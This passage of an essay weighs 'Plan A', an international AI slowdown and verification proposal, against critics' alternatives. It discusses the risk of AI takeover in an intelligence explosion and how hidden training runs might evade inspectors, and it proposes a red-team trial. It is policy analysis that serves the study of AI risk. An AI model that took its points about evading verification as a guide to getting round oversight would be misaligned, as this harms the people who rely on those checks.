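The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent cheating. Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating or respond to it in time, but he worries most about whether they would respond at all. Fear of retaliation holds each side back in a nuclear stand-off, and under Plan A it might stop China from punishing American cheating, since China would lose its own data centres in return. Factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, and by then they could make up most of the physical economy.

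The size of the problem depends on how high the risk would be without Plan A. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster hardly matters. If the risk is only 10% because a shortage of computing power would prevent any explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without the plan, 10% if the deal holds, and 80% if it breaks down. The plan then lowers the overall risk if a breakdown is less than about 71% likely. That limit is 50 ÷ 70, because a deal that holds lowers the risk by 50 percentage points compared with no plan, and the risk is 70 points higher after a breakdown than if the deal holds. If the risk is still 10% if the deal holds, but only 20% without the plan and 50% after a breakdown, the limit falls to 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

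A reader who thinks the two cases are equally likely can average them, which gives 40% without the plan and 65% after a breakdown. The limit is then about 55%.

If the deal has to last ten years, a 71% limit allows a nearly 12% chance of collapse each year, and a 25% limit allows less than 3%. Alexander cites as precedents the START treaties between the US and Russia, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A deal about as durable as START, with a 1 in 30 chance of collapsing each year, would have a 29% chance of collapsing within ten years. That is above the limit in the low-risk case but well below it in the high-risk case.

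The authors are all closer to the high-risk case. Even Greenblatt, the most optimistic of them, puts the risk of takeover in a race at 45%. Their recommendation makes sense given that belief, and a reader who thinks the risk is much lower has a good reason to reject it.

The sum leaves out two points in the plan's favour, both of which would lower the figure for the risk after a breakdown. Alignment research done before a breakdown would make later AI safer, and an early breakdown would leave less extra computing power than a late one. The sum also leaves out Davidson's worry that China would catch up under the deal and might then win a renewed race.

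Davidson proposes an alternative that might be better. Governments could ban new data centres and chip factories first, and let software improve slowly. If this went badly, they could still allow more hardware later, whereas hardly anyone would agree to demolish existing data centres. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily, and that improving it may produce AI that is harder to understand. Davidson isn't sure which order is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A. He had raised the problem on a draft of the plan, so it was known before publication.

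### Too weak, or unnecessary

Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he doubts people would listen.

But he also thinks that trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S, an indefinite halt, which he gives some chance of working. Trying Plan A therefore "doesn't look completely fatal" to him. Open research would help, because the evidence would not stay inside a few companies. But Davidson's point suggests that trying Plan A first could make Plan S harder to keep, because a halt agreed in 2036 would have to hold in a world with hundreds of times more computing power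 than in 2030.

AI 2040 says that Plan S might be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A mainly because it expects that a halt would collapse within a decade or so, after less progress on alignment than under Plan A. This choice depends on how long a deal can last and how hard alignment is, and the paper has no firm evidence about either.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees from the other direction. He finds the whole plan so implausible that he is not sure where to start. He sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies nearly unlimited power and people like him, who do not. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

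The forecasting record behind Plan A only partly answers Lee. In August 2026, the forecasters themselves estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, which is impressive for a forecast that many people found absurd. But that is evidence about how fast AI improves, whereas Lee doubts how much a very capable AI could do in the world. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who helps companies adopt AI, gave specific reasons for this doubt, saying that legal liability, purchasing rules and unwritten knowledge hold back even excellent systems, and that so far better models have needed more people to install them.

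James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute has similar doubts about the plan's economics, especially growth of 50% in a single year. Mowshowitz thinks the advice would still hold if growth were much slower. That is true of the safety measures, but Alexander's political argument is that AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. With ordinary growth, governments would have far less to offer the people and countries that lose from the deal.

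Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know whether Lee or the authors are right. He suggests that both sides agree now on a list of events, such as unemployment above 25% or a very severe pandemic, and take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them happen. Both sides could accept this, since Lee's side expects none of the events and the authors' side expects them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since people have mostly ignored earlier warning signs. An agreement between a few critics and supporters would bind no government, but it would help people judge later whose forecast was wrong.

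### What partial versions are worth

Greenblatt argues that Plan A would still be useful if implemented partially or clumsily. Verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest, and a poor version could develop into a better one. If so, a plan with a 5–20% chance of happening could still be worth promoting for the parts that governments might adopt.

The argument is strongest for verification. A government that knows where the chips are can use that knowledge in Plan A, in Plan S or in some smaller deal nobody has thought of yet. The argument is weaker for open research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted tight secrecy instead. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for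 the public to judge the risks. In the full plan, governments also ban dangerous methods and monitor the chips. Without those controls, openness might mostly help reckless developers catch up.

Growth in computing power without a credible way to reverse it would be the worst part of the plan to adopt on its own. It would add to what Davidson compares to dry wood, with no way to stop a fire. Greenblatt is therefore right about some partial versions of the plan and wrong about others, so supporters should say which parts they want.

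Kokotajlo has already moved towards a smaller first step, in which the US regulates its own companies and then invites China to match it. He argues that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. Hamamoto reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Kokotajlo recommended that AI companies be much more open and that the leading ones cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to about 10%. This approach doesn't commit anyone to building data centres in range of a rival's weapons, and it is close to Plan C+, which AI 2040 describes as more likely than Plan A but much less safe.

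Plan A deserves serious study and limited support. Mowshowitz, for example, recommends reading it and working on its problems but says at the start that he does not endorse it. Anyone who does endorse it should state their conditions and name the parts they support. Plan A's existence is not a reason to oppose smaller measures or to worry less about the AI race.

Funders can do more, because the verification equipment is useful under several plans and takes time to build. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups working on it, thinks the equipment would be ready in one to two years. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and says verification might add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

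A much cheaper trial could come first. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a working data centre, and another would try to find it within hours. If the second team usually failed, Plan A's deterrent would rarely be triggered. Davidson's alternative would then look better, because inspectors can see a new chip factory more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.
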